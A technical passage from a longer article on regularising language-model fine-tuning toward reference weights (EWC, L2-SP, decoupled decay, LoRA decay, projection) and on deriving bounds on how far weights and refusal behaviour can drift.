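The smallest coefficient now controls the bound, so there is no bound if any $F_i$ is zero. A weight radius for a network has the same weakness. EWC does not limit the weights uniformly, but it lets them move freely where the estimate indicates that movement is harmless.

Weighting the penalty by the Fisher information matrix $F$ links it more closely to the network's behaviour, because for a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is approximately $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}F\delta$. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) relies on this property and on the fact that the Fisher distance, unlike plain distance, does not depend on how the network is parameterised. For example, in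 a network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero, one can multiply all the weights into a unit by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10 without changing the function. The L2-SP penalty for the same relative change to the incoming weights is then 100 times as large, while the EWC penalty stays the same.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and tested it on permuted MNIST, where each new task applies one fixed shuffle of the pixels to every image of a handwritten digit. The tasks are equally hard, but each needs a different solution. A network trained with plain gradient descent forgot the first task as it learned the next, while one trained with EWC learned the second task well and kept the first. They also trained a reinforcement-learning agent on a sequence of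 Atari games. Plain training left it competent at no more than one game at a time. EWC let it stay competent at several, although it did not match separate networks trained for each game.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the permuted-digit test and added a version with rotated digits. Networks trained with EWC again forgot much less than networks trained without it, but they learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

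It is less clear how much of EWC's retention comes from the importance weights. In 2018, Li and colleagues tested a version of L2-SP with Fisher weights. Source accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points less than with uniform weights, for example by 4.9 points instead of 5.3 after fine-tuning on indoor scenes, and performance on the new tasks did not differ significantly. In that setting, the uniform anchor already provided nearly all of the benefit.

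Computing importance weights also requires data from the earlier task. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's language model rarely has its training data and has to use a substitute sample. If that sample contains no requests for help with malware, weights that matter only for refusing such requests can get an importance near zero. EWC will then barely penalize changes to them, whereas a uniform anchor would penalize those changes as much as any others.

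#### Errors in the importance estimate

The diagonal approximation is used to save memory. *FGGM* (2026) notes that storage for the full Fisher matrix grows with the square of the number of weights. For a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the full Fisher matrix would have about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries.

Keeping only the diagonal ignores interactions between weights. Suppose 100 weights affect the output only through their sum, and each has importance $c$. If they all rise by $\delta$, the full matrix gives a penalty of $\tfrac12 c(100\delta)^2 = 5{,}000\,c\delta^2$, while the diagonal gives $50\,c\delta^2$, which is 100 times too small. If half of them rise by $\delta$ and half fall by $\delta$, the output doesn't change, but the diagonal penalty is still $50\,c\delta^2$. EWC can therefore penalise a coordinated change that alters behaviour too little, and penalise a harmless one just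 as much.

The diagonal entries may also be inaccurate. The true Fisher averages squared gradients over outputs drawn from the model, while the *empirical Fisher* uses the labels in the dataset. Grosse (2022), in the lecture *Adaptive Gradient Methods, Normalization, and Weight Decay*, explains that the empirical version is more convenient and resembles the true one when the model is well specified and fits the data well, but can otherwise differ greatly. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found that the most common method in continual learning is even cruder, because it squares a gradient already averaged over a batch. If two examples have gradients of $+1$ and $-1$, their average squared gradient is 1, but the square of their average is 0, so the weight looks unimportant.

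Wiest (2026) shows in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* that EWC with the empirical Fisher weights each old example by the size of its loss gradient. Examples that the model handles well have tiny gradients, so they contribute almost nothing to the importance estimate, even though later training can still make the model forget them.

A calculation with one weight shows how much this could matter for refusals. Suppose the weight equals the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ of refusing a request, where $p$ is the probability of refusal. The true Fisher is then $p(1-p)$, and the empirical Fisher, computed with refusal as the label, is $(1-p)^2$. Suppose also that fine-tuning lowers the refusal probability to 0.50.

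| Refusal probability before | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher | Divergence estimated from the true Fisher | Actual KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.024 | 0.69 |

Losing the more reliable refusal is the larger change in behaviour, but its penalty is about nine times smaller, or about a thousand times smaller with the empirical Fisher. This is because the quadratic approximation holds only for small changes, and when a model is confident, small changes in the weight have almost no effect on the output. A real network shares its weights among many prompts, so borderline prompts may protect the same weights, but EWC does not ensure that they do.

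Importance weights make sense when a developer has good examples of the behaviour to be preserved, especially if a uniform anchor strong enough to preserve it prevents the model from learning the new task. Without such examples, the uniform anchor is safer. The developer can also add a small constant to every $F_i$, which restores a lower limit on the pull and therefore a bound.

### How the pull enters the update

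In a training script, "weight decay" nearly always means decay toward zero. Under plain gradient descent the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta).$$

With a learning rate $\eta=10^{-5}$ and $\lambda=0.1$, a weight with no task gradient shrinks by 0.1% in 1,000 steps. This slow shrinkage affects every weight, including those that the fine-tuning data don't involve. Decay toward the reference adds $\eta\lambda\theta_{\text{ref}}$ to this update, so each step mixes a small share of the reference model into the current one, and a weight with no task gradient stays where it was.

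#### Coupled and decoupled decay under Adam

Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each weight. It keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, and moves each weight by $-\eta\, m/\sqrt v$ (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). An anchor can enter in two ways. In *coupled* decay, the penalty's gradient $\lambda(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$ joins the task gradient before Adam computes $m$ and $v$. In *decoupled* decay, the pull bypasses both averages:

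$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v} - \eta\lambda(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

Under plain gradient descent, the coupled and decoupled pulls are identical. Adam divides the coupled pull by $\sqrt v$ but not the decoupled one. As an example, two weights are each 0.1 away from their reference values, with $\lambda=0.01$, and the typical task gradient is 1 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second.

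| Typical task gradient | Coupled pull per step | Decoupled pull per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.001\,\eta$ | $0.001\,\eta$ |
| 0.01 | $0.1\,\eta$ | $0.001\,\eta$ |

Coupled decay thus returns a weight to its reference most slowly where the fine-tuning gradients are largest.

The resting points differ too. With coupled decay, the task gradient and the penalty's gradient must cancel, as in L2-SP, and Adam's rescaling affects only the route. For decoupled decay, Grosse works backward from the update to the penalty that it implies. His version decays toward zero, and the same algebra with a reference gives

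$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\sqrt{v_i}\,(\theta_i-\theta_{\text{ref},i})^2 ,$$

provided that $v$ changes slowly enough to count as fixed. This has the form of EWC's penalty, with $\sqrt{v_i}$ as the importance weight. Grosse notes that one can interpret $v$ as the diagonal of an empirical Fisher matrix. But $v$ comes from the gradients of the *new* task, so the implied penalty is stiffest where the new data push hardest, and it contains no information about the old task.

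Coupled decay is the right choice for someone who wants to state the objective accurately, since the run minimises the loss plus $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$. Liu and colleagues implement their anchor this way in the image experiments. Decoupled decay gives $\lambda$ the same meaning for every weight, which makes it easier to calculate a weight radius. Grosse also reports that decoupled decay works much better than an L2 penalty with several optimisers. That evidence comes from decay toward zero and concerns performance on the training task, so it is only a weak reason to expect better retention from a decoupled anchor.

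Coupled decay toward zero is risky under Adam. If a French word never appears in the tax data, the task gradient for its input weights is exactly zero, so the penalty supplies the whole gradient, and dividing by $\sqrt v$ cancels the gradient's size. Each weight then moves toward zero by nearly $\eta$ per step at first, almost regardless of $\lambda$. With $\eta=10^{-5}$, a weight of 0.02 loses roughly 40% of its value in 1,000 steps, compared with 0.1% under decoupled decay. An anchor avoids this problem, whether coupled or decoupled, because its pull is zero as long as the weight is at its reference.

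#### Decay on LoRA factors

With LoRA, decay toward zero already anchors the weights. The weight matrix is $W = W_0 + BA$, so shrinking the factors $B$ and $A$ pulls $W$ toward the base model's $W_0$, and no separate copy of the reference weights is needed.

This pull behaves differently from that of L2-SP. With a single weight, $w = w_0 + ba$, and the penalty is $\tfrac\lambda2(a^2+b^2)$. For a given change $ba$, the smallest possible value of the penalty is $\lambda|ba|$, which it reaches when $a$ and $b$ are equal in size. The cost therefore grows in proportion to the change and not to its square. (For matrices, the corresponding quantity is $\lambda$ times the sum of the singular values of $BA$.)

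Let $w_0=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, and let the task loss be $\tfrac12(w-w^*)^2$.

| Task optimum $w^*$ | Resting point with L2-SP | Resting point with decay on LoRA factors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.909 | 1.9 |
| 1.05 | 1.045 | 1 |

In the lower row, the task gradient at the base model is 0.05, less than $\lambda$, so the factors decay to zero and the change disappears. Decay on the factors removes small changes and reduces large ones by a fixed amount. Adam shifts the threshold, but the factors still decay toward the base model.

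The reference here is always $W_0$, which may not be the approved model. If the approved model is a base model plus an adapter, training that adapter further with decay will gradually undo the approved changes. The remedy is to add the approved $BA$ into $W_0$ first, then start a new pair of factors whose product is zero.

### A reference that stays or moves

Full fine-tuning raises the same question. A chat model has usually been trained further after pretraining, and that training taught it to refuse some requests. Anchoring it to the original pretrained weights would pull it back toward a model without those refusals. The reference should therefore be a model whose behaviour someone has checked. It is still an open question whether to replace the reference after each further round of training.

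EWC's derivation covers two tasks, as *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) points out. With more tasks, one option is to keep a separate penalty for each earlier task, with its own reference weights and importance weights. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks* writes EWC in this form. Each additional task then requires storing two more numbers per network weight.

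In *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, Huszár (2017) objected to the separate penalties. After tasks A and B, Bayes' rule with the same approximation gives a single Gaussian centred on the latest weights, with importance weights that are the sums of those for A and B. This Gaussian already includes the information about A, so a separate penalty for A counts that task twice.

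*Online EWC*, which Schwarz and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps only one penalty. After each task the latest weights become the reference, and the importance weights become

$$F \leftarrow \gamma F_{\text{old}} + F_{\text{new}}, \qquad 0<\gamma\le 1 .$$

A value of $\gamma$ below 1 makes old importance weights decay. This addresses the criticism in *Hidden Markov Neural Networks* that standard EWC and similar methods cannot discard outdated information.

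However, the statistically cleaner version holds the network less tightly. Suppose the training data push one weight in the same direction with the same force in every round, and each round assigns that weight the same importance. If the weight moves one unit in the first round, its distance from the original value is as follows.

| Reference | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights throughout | 1 | 1 |
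| A separate penalty for every earlier round | 1 | 1 |
| Latest weights, importance adds up ($\gamma=1$) | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Latest weights, importance fades ($\gamma=0.9$) | 3.3 | 12.7 |
| Latest weights, same strength every round | 10 | 100 |

The double counting that Huszár criticised keeps the weight as close to its original value as a fixed reference does. A uniform anchor to the latest weights limits how far the weights move in each round, but their total drift grows without limit. Leakage would fail in the same way if an engineer kept resetting $\theta_0$ to the current estimate, because the reference would follow the drift.

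A fixed reference therefore better supports any claim about total change. Its drawback is a bias that grows over time, because it also pulls the model back toward errors in the original weights that later updates may have corrected. Moving the reference makes sense when someone tests the model before each move and records its distance from the original weights. Without both checks, a moving anchor limits only how fast the weights drift.

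*Lisa* (short for Lazy Safety Alignment), which Huang and colleagues published in 2024, moves its reference many times within a single fine-tuning run. It alternates between two phases, one that trains on safety examples and one that trains on the user's data. Each phase adds a *proximal term*, a squared-distance penalty centred on the weights at the last switch:

$$L_{\text{phase}}(\theta)+\frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_{\text{switch}}\|^2 .$$

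This keeps each phase from moving the weights too far from where the other left them. The strength $\rho$ has the same role as $\lambda$, but it doesn't keep the model near its starting point.

To see why, take one weight that starts at 0, where the safety loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ has its minimum, and let the user's loss be $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. If each phase runs until it converges, the weight ends up alternating between two values:

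| $\rho$ | After a safety phase | After a user phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

A larger $\rho$ makes the swings smaller, but the weight still settles around 0.5, where the two losses balance. The safety data keep it from reaching 1 by supplying the corrective feedback that ordinary anchoring lacks. Lisa's correction covers only the types of harmful request that the safety examples contain or resemble. Other types produce no gradient in the safety phase, and the proximal term only slows the loss of refusal on them.

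## Setting the anchor strength and calculating how far the weights can move

An anchor strength of 0.01 can hold a network tightly in one training set-up and have almost no effect in another. The effect depends on how the anchor's pull enters the update, what limits the size of the task gradients, and how long the run lasts. In the derivations below, $\delta=\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the displacement from the reference weights. Training starts at those weights unless stated otherwise, so $\delta$ starts at zero.

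### A limit from the penalised loss

Fine-tuning with a uniform anchor minimises

$$J(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|^2 .$$

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $\dot\theta=-\nabla J$. Along it, the chain rule gives $\dot J=-\|\nabla J\|^2\le 0$, so $J$ never rises above its starting value, which is $L(\theta_0)$ because the penalty starts at zero. Therefore, at every later time,

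$$L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|^2\le L(\theta_0).$$

The usual language-model loss, cross-entropy, cannot be negative. Dropping $L(\theta)$ from the left-hand side leaves

$$\|\delta\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2L(\theta_0)}{\lambda}} .$$

A starting loss of 2 and $\lambda=0.01$ give a weight radius of 20. Keeping $L(\theta)$ gives a tighter limit because it replaces the starting loss with the fall in the loss. If the loss falls only from 2 to 1.5, the weights are at most 10 from the reference.

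The penalised loss $J$ serves the same purpose here as the Lyapunov function $V$ in the leakage proof, because it contains a squared distance and cannot grow. Unlike $V$, $J$ measures distance from the stored weights. The proof using $J$ works for any differentiable, non-negative loss, however nonlinear the network is.

A distance of 20 can be small or large, depending on which weights change. If the change is spread evenly over 7 billion weights, each weight moves by 0.00024. If it is confined to one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with entries of about 0.02, it is roughly a quarter of the matrix's norm.

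Real training takes finite steps, but gradient descent on the full dataset still keeps $J$ from rising if the learning rate is below $2/(H+\lambda)$, where $H$ is the largest curvature of the loss along the training path. Fine-tuning on small random batches has no such guarantee, because a step that lowers $J$ on one batch can raise it on the whole dataset. If an engineer checks afterwards that $J$ ended no higher than it began, the limit on distance from the reference weights holds for any optimiser. But anyone who has the final weights can measure that distance directly, so a proven limit is mainly useful for guarantees about future runs.

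#### Weights with zero importance

For EWC, the same argument limits a weighted distance, $\sum_i F_i\delta_i^2\le 2L(\theta_0)/\lambda$, so for each weight

$$|\delta_i|\le\sqrt{\frac{2L(\theta_0)}{\lambda F_i}} .$$

With the same starting loss and $\lambda$, a weight can move by up to 20 if its importance is 1 and by up to 2,000 if its importance is 0.0001. If its importance is zero, the penalty doesn't limit how far it can move. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty of exactly this form to protect a language model's refusals.

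A weight with zero importance can drift. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and equals the log-odds of the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, so the task loss is $\ln(1+e^{-\theta})$. Under gradient flow with no pull toward its starting value, the weight reaches 9.2 at time 10,000 and 13.8 at time 1,000,000, and it never stops growing as the loss falls. A uniform anchor with $\lambda=0.01$ stops it at about 3.4. Adding a small constant to every importance in EWC gives only a loose limit on the drift, which is 200 for a constant of 0.01 and a starting loss of 2.

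### Noisy steps with clipped gradients

*Clipping* shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds a chosen value $C$. It allows a proof that covers random batches. Let $g_k$ be the clipped task gradient at step $k$. The anchored update is then

$$\delta_{k+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\delta_k-\eta g_k,\qquad \|g_k\|\le C .$$

If $\|\delta_k\|\le C/\lambda$ and $\eta\lambda\le1$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\delta_{k+1}\|\le(1-\eta\lambda)\frac{C}{\lambda}+\eta C=\frac{C}{\lambda}.$$

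The weights start inside this radius, so they never leave it. The proof depends only on the size of the gradients, so it also covers mislabelled and deliberately harmful data. Clipping imposes a bound on the gradients, which replaces the control engineer's assumption that disturbances are bounded.

Xie and Li prove a more general version for any norm and any learning-rate schedule in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024). They state it for decay toward zero, but the algebra is the same for $\delta$. If training starts outside the radius, the excess shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the sum of the learning rates so far.

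With $C=1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the radius $C/\lambda$ is 100, five times the penalised-loss limit in the earlier example. However, the radius shrinks faster as $\lambda$ increases. Raising $\lambda$ a hundredfold divides the radius by 100 but divides the penalised-loss limit, $\sqrt{2L(\theta_0)/\lambda}$, by only 10.

The proof relies on the script clipping the task gradient before adding the pull. If the penalty is part of the loss, an ordinary script clips the sum of the two instead. A steady task gradient of norm 50 then keeps moving the weights until the pull also reaches 50, at a distance of 5,000. Clipping the sum slows the weights but does not change where they stop.

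### Decoupled decay under Adam

AdamW is Adam with decoupled decay. For each weight, it updates two averages, $m\leftarrow\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)g$ and $v\leftarrow\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)g^2$, with defaults $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$. When the gradient is steady, $m/\sqrt v$ has magnitude close to 1, regardless of the gradient's scale. Applying the clipping argument to one coordinate with $C=1$ then suggests that each weight can move by at most $1/\lambda$.

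A single Adam step can be larger than that, because $v$ responds more slowly than $m$ when gradients suddenly grow. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the largest possible ratio:

$$\frac{|m|}{\sqrt v}\le\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)(1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2)}}\approx 7.27$$

at the default settings. *On a Conjecture Regarding the Adam Optimizer* (2021) derives the same ceiling and shows that Adam's correction for its first steps does not raise it at these settings. A looser bound in *High Probability Convergence of Adam Under Unbounded Gradients and Affine Variance Noise* (2023) comes to about 31.8. More recently, *Uniform a priori bounds and error analysis for the Adam stochastic gradient* (2026) also bounds the step for arbitrary gradients. The safe constant is therefore 7.27, and each coordinate obeys $|\delta_i|\le7.27/\lambda$.

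Steps of this size cannot continue for long, since $v$ catches up. Xie and Li use this to prove a sharper limit for a constant learning rate. After $T$ steps from the reference,

$$|\delta_i|\le\frac1\lambda+\frac{\eta(\beta_2-\beta_1)\left[2K+\beta_1^T+(1-\eta\lambda)^T\right]}{2(1-\beta_2)\,|1-\eta\lambda-\beta_1|},$$

where $K$ is the largest value of $|\ln(v_t/v_1)|$ during the run. Their version of AdamW leaves out the early-step correction. With $\eta=10^{-5}$, $\lambda=0.01$ and a $v$ that changes by a factor of up to a million, the limit is about 100.14, so $1/\lambda$ is an accurate summary.

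The $1/\lambda$ limit stops being accurate when $\eta\lambda$ is not small compared with $1-\beta_2$. Xie and Li trained a small transformer on newspaper text for 12,800 passes, with $\lambda$ at 1 or 2. The largest weight stayed within the limit when $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were equal, or were 0.9 and 0.95. With the default values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, it exceeded the limit because $\eta\lambda$ was at least 0.003 and $1-\beta_2$ is only 0.001. For very strong anchors, the sharper formula can give a looser limit than $7.27/\lambda$. At $\eta=10^{-5}$ and $\lambda=1{,}000$, the maximum displacement is about 0.15 under the sharper formula and 0.0073 under $7.27/\lambda$.

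These limits apply to each coordinate separately. A limit of 100 is no practical restriction on a weight of 0.02, and across 7 billion weights it allows a Euclidean distance of more than 8 million.

### When the run ends before the anchor acts

Weights do not move by 100 during fine-tuning, but the anchor is seldom the reason. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) shows that the weights AdamW produces are a moving average of its past updates, reaching back about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With decay toward a reference, the displacement from that reference is the same kind of average. At $\eta=10^{-5}$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the anchor needs about 10 million steps to take effect.

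If each Adam step has size at most $\eta$, then after $T$ steps

$$|\delta_i|\le\frac1\lambda\left[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T\right].$$

For 3,000 steps this is 0.0299955. Without any anchor, the limit would be $\eta T=0.03$. So the anchor has reduced the possible movement by 0.015%, and the learning rate and the length of the run account for the rest of the restriction. (A guarantee that allows for Adam's largest steps is about seven times looser, 0.22. A weight whose gradients are pure noise will typically end up only about $\eta\sqrt T$, or 0.0005, from where it started.)

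An anchor therefore begins to matter when $\eta\lambda T$ approaches 1. If the learning rate varies, $\eta T$ becomes the sum of the learning rates. In the example, $\lambda\approx33$ brings the product to about 1 and lowers the limit from 0.03 to 0.019.

The anchor had a much stronger effect in the L2-SP image experiments. Li and colleagues trained for 9,000 steps with initial learning rates between 0.005 and 0.02, cut tenfold after step 6,000. They used momentum of 0.9, which multiplies the effect of a steady gradient by ten. At $\lambda=0.01$, the product is between 3 and 13, compared with 0.0003 in the language-model example. Even at the lowest of those learning rates, a weight with no task gradient would lose about 96% of its displacement. A $\lambda$ that anchors strongly in an image paper can therefore have almost no effect when copied into a language-model script.

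Adding the pull to the gradient, so that Adam rescales it, changes the timescale. A gradient of norm 1 spread over 10 billion weights is about 0.00001 per weight, and Adam divides the coupled pull by roughly this number. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $\eta=10^{-5}$, the pull then removes about 1% of the displacement per step and acts within some 100 steps, compared with 10 million steps under decoupled decay.

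Differences in software conventions can cause an equally large error. PyTorch multiplies the decay by the learning rate, but the original AdamW paper defined it differently, as Wang and Aitchison point out. A script that applies $\lambda$ without multiplying it by the learning rate would also have a timescale of 100 steps.

Wang and Aitchison also offer a rule for choosing $\lambda$. In their image and language experiments, the best timescale, measured in passes through the dataset, stayed roughly constant, so the best $\lambda$ fell as the dataset grew. This rule concerns accuracy when weights decay toward zero, and it conflicts with keeping the weights within a fixed radius. If $\lambda$ falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps, the anchor keeps the same relative influence, but the weights can move farther in a longer run. Guaranteeing a particular radius therefore requires keeping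 $\lambda$ fixed as the dataset grows.

#### The settings of Alssum and colleagues

Language-model training typically uses a decay of 0.1, according to *Straight to Zero* (2025). Alssum and colleagues use this value too, with LoRA of rank 8 and a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. For the mathematics and sentiment tasks they train on 5,000 examples, three times over, in batches of 5, which makes 3,000 steps. If every step used the peak rate, decay would shrink a LoRA factor with no task gradient by

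$$5\times10^{-5}\times0.1\times3{,}000=1.5\%.$$

The actual learning rate rises to its peak during the first tenth of the run and then falls along a cosine curve. If it falls to zero, the average rate is half the peak, and the shrinkage is about 0.75%. The coding task has 10,000 examples and therefore 6,000 steps, which doubles both shrinkage figures.

This calculation assumes decoupled decay, but Alssum and colleagues do not name their optimiser. If they added the penalty to the loss and used Adam, a factor with no task gradient could shrink much more.

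Alssum and colleagues also leave unclear which weights the decay pulls toward. Fine-tuning starts from the safety-aligned model, but they do not say whether they first merged the aligned adapter into the fixed weights. If they did not, decay pulls toward the model as it was before alignment. Even then, a 1.5% shrinkage of both factors would remove only about 3% of their product, so decoupled decay is unlikely to have either caused the loss of refusals in these experiments or protected against it.

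### A penalty or a hard limit

A developer could make the decoupled anchor strong enough to guarantee a useful radius. Under AdamW, $\lambda=7{,}270$ is enough to keep every weight within 0.001 of its reference. But a weight with a steady gradient would then stop after moving only about 0.00014, about a seventh of the permitted distance, because this $\lambda$ is set high enough to allow for rare steps seven times larger than the usual ones.

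Projection avoids this cost. After each update, the training script checks the distance from the reference and, if it exceeds the permitted radius $\gamma$, scales the displacement back:

$$\delta\leftarrow\frac{\delta}{\max(1,\ \|\delta\|/\gamma)} .$$

With a radius of 1, if an update leaves the weights at distance 1.25 from the reference, their displacement from it is multiplied by 0.8. An update that ends at distance 0.9 is unchanged. The weights therefore stay within the radius after every step, for any optimiser, learning rate or data. Like the switching leak in adaptive control, the constraint has no effect inside the radius. This avoids biasing the weights toward the reference, but it also lets even irrelevant gradients move them anywhere within the radius.

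*Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil, 2020) compared the two approaches on image classification. Each layer had its own limit on how far its weights could move. The total radius is the square root of the sum of the squared layer radii, so 100 layers with a radius of 0.1 each give a total radius of 1. All runs used Adam, and hyperparameters were chosen for each method with a 20-trial search. The table gives mean accuracy over five runs for ResNet-101, a large convolutional network. Both columns use Euclidean distance.

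| New task | L2-SP penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 60.2% | 69.6% |
| Butterflies | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| Flowers | 83.1% | 86.9% |
| Pets | 86.2% | 90.5% |
| Faces of public figures | 83.8% | 84.1% |
| Textures | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| Caltech objects | 79.9% | 78.5% |

Projection did better on six of the seven tasks, although the difference on faces is much smaller than the variation between runs. A version that limited the sum of absolute changes in each row of a weight matrix had an even better average rank. Gouk and colleagues also tested that version in an older set-up whose test data overlap with the pretraining data. Its lead over published L2-SP results almost disappeared there, with accuracies of 88.7% against 88.3% for L2-SP on dogs, 79.6% against 79.5% on birds, and 86.3% against 86.4% on food. They suspect that any method that stays close enough to the pretrained weights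 will do well when the data overlap in this way. All of these figures measure accuracy on the new task, so they don't show whether projection preserves old behaviour better.

In simple convex problems, every penalty strength $\lambda$ gives the same solution as some radius $\gamma$, but only if training continues until the penalised loss converges. Gouk and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off while the training loss was still falling, so a developer who stops when accuracy stops improving will probably stop too early for the equivalence to hold. After training on a pets dataset, they found that many of the projected layers lay exactly on their boundary. The penalty also reduced the layers' distances from their pretrained weights, but did not hold them to any comparable limit.

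Projection is better than a penalty for ensuring that the weights stay within a set distance of the reference weights. It needs the same stored copy of the reference weights as L2-SP, and its setting is the radius itself. Its guarantee covers only the distance. Under Adam, projection is a heuristic with no proof that training converges, as Gouk and colleagues acknowledge. A penalty is still reasonable for discouraging unnecessary movement within the limit, and a training script can use both.

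### Twelve updates in a row

Suppose a developer updates a model every month for a year and limits each update to a radius of 1. If each update uses the latest weights as its reference, the final weights can be at most 12 from the original weights, by the triangle inequality. They are exactly 12 away if every update moves the full distance of 1 in the same direction, and $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, away if the full-length updates are all at right angles. If the developer instead keeps the original weights as the reference and projects the weights onto the ball of radius 1 around them, the distance is at most 1 after any number of updates.

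A fixed reference gives this result for only some types of limit. From the second update onward, training starts away from the reference, so the penalised loss starts at $L(\theta)$ plus the penalty carried over from earlier updates. The limit on the squared distance therefore grows by $2L/\lambda$ with each update, where $L$ is the new task's starting loss. The clipping limit does not grow, because its proof covers any starting point inside the radius.

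| Source of the limit (1 for a single update) | Fixed reference, after 12 updates | Moving reference, after 12 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1 | 12 |
| Clipped task gradients, $C/\lambda=1$ | 1 | 12 |
| Penalised loss, $2L/\lambda=1$ each time | 3.5 | 12 |

Restarting every update from the reference weights would bring the 3.5 back to 1, at the price of relearning the earlier tasks.

With a fixed reference, two successive versions can still be 2 apart, because one update can cross the ball from one side to the other. To limit both the monthly change and the yearly total, a developer can project onto both balls, or keep the moving reference and give each update a radius of 1/12.

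The choice of reference hardly matters if training ends long before the anchor has much effect. At the settings used above, $\eta=10^{-5}$ and $\lambda=0.01$, twelve runs of 3,000 steps total 36,000 steps, far short of the anchor's timescale of $1/(\eta\lambda)$, or 10 million steps. If each step changes a coordinate by at most $\eta$, the coordinate could move by up to 0.36 without an anchor, and a fixed anchor would lower this limit by less than 0.2%.

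## From a limit on weights to a limit on behaviour

A weight radius limits how far the weights can move, but a developer still has to work out how much the outputs can change within that distance. For a linear model, this can be calculated exactly. For a deep network, general theorems are almost useless, but fairly good estimates are possible when the weights move only a little.

### A linear model

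Suppose the log-odds of refusing a request are $w^{\top}x$, where $x$ is a fixed list of the request's features and $w$ is the list of weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\delta$, with $\|\delta\|\le R$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\delta^{\top}x|\le R\,\|x\| .$$

A displacement of length $R$ along $x$ reaches this limit, so no tighter one exists. With $R=0.1$ and $\|x\|=10$, the log-odds can change by at most 1. A refusal probability of 0.90 can then fall no lower than 0.77, and one of 0.999 no lower than 0.997.

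This covers every request whose features are no larger than 10, including requests that nobody tested. The leakage proof relied on the same linearity.

### Multiplying through the layers

In a deep network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a simple function such as a ReLU. Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, write out how a change in the weights travels through such a network. For the same input to the old and new networks, and leaving out constant offsets, the change before the ReLU in layer $l$ is

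$$\Delta s_l=\Delta W_l\,a_{l-1}+W_l\,\Delta a_{l-1},$$

where $a_{l-1}$ is the old activation entering the layer and $W_l$ is the new matrix. The first term is the change that this layer creates, and the second is the change that arrives from earlier layers.

A ReLU never enlarges a difference. If the norm of a matrix means the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, then changing layer $k$ alone changes the output by at most

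$$\|\Delta W_k\|\,\|x\|\prod_{j\ne k}\|W_j\| .$$

In a network with ten layers of norm 3, the product is $3^9=19{,}683$. With the same radius and input size as in the linear example, the limit on the change in log-odds is therefore 19,683 instead of 1, which is too large to rule out any realistic change. Guaranteeing a change of at most 1 would require a radius of about 0.000005.

The bound is so loose because it assumes that every layer receives its input in exactly the direction that the layer stretches most. A large square matrix of independent random entries with norm 3 stretches a typical vector by only about 1.5, and a ReLU that switches off half the units shrinks it by a factor of about $\sqrt2$. Each layer then multiplies a change by about 1.06, and nine layers multiply it by about 1.7. Trained matrices are not random, so 1.7 is not a guarantee either, but it shows how far the worst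 case can be from the typical one. (In a transformer, the attention layers also multiply activations by each other, so a bound of this kind needs a limit on the activations as well.)

### Fixed weights and moving activations

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, make a more sweeping objection. They argue that a limit on the weights cannot preserve refusals even if the weights hardly move. For a single layer with old weights $W_0$, old input $h_0$ and activation function $f$, they write

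$$\Delta y\approx f'(W_0h_0)\odot\left(W_0\,\Delta h+\Delta W\,h_0\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Setting $\Delta W$ to zero still leaves $W_0\,\Delta h$, so the output can change a great deal if the activations entering the layer do.

This is correct for one layer considered alone, but the activations entering a layer come from the layers before it. Given the same prompt, the first layer receives the same input in both models, so if its weights are unchanged, its output is too. The same reasoning applies to each later layer in turn. $\Delta h$ can therefore be nonzero only if an earlier layer's weights or the prompt has changed. A different prompt, such as a jailbreak, would change the activations in the reference model as well. If the weight limit covers every layer, the layer-product bound also limits $\Delta h$, however loosely.

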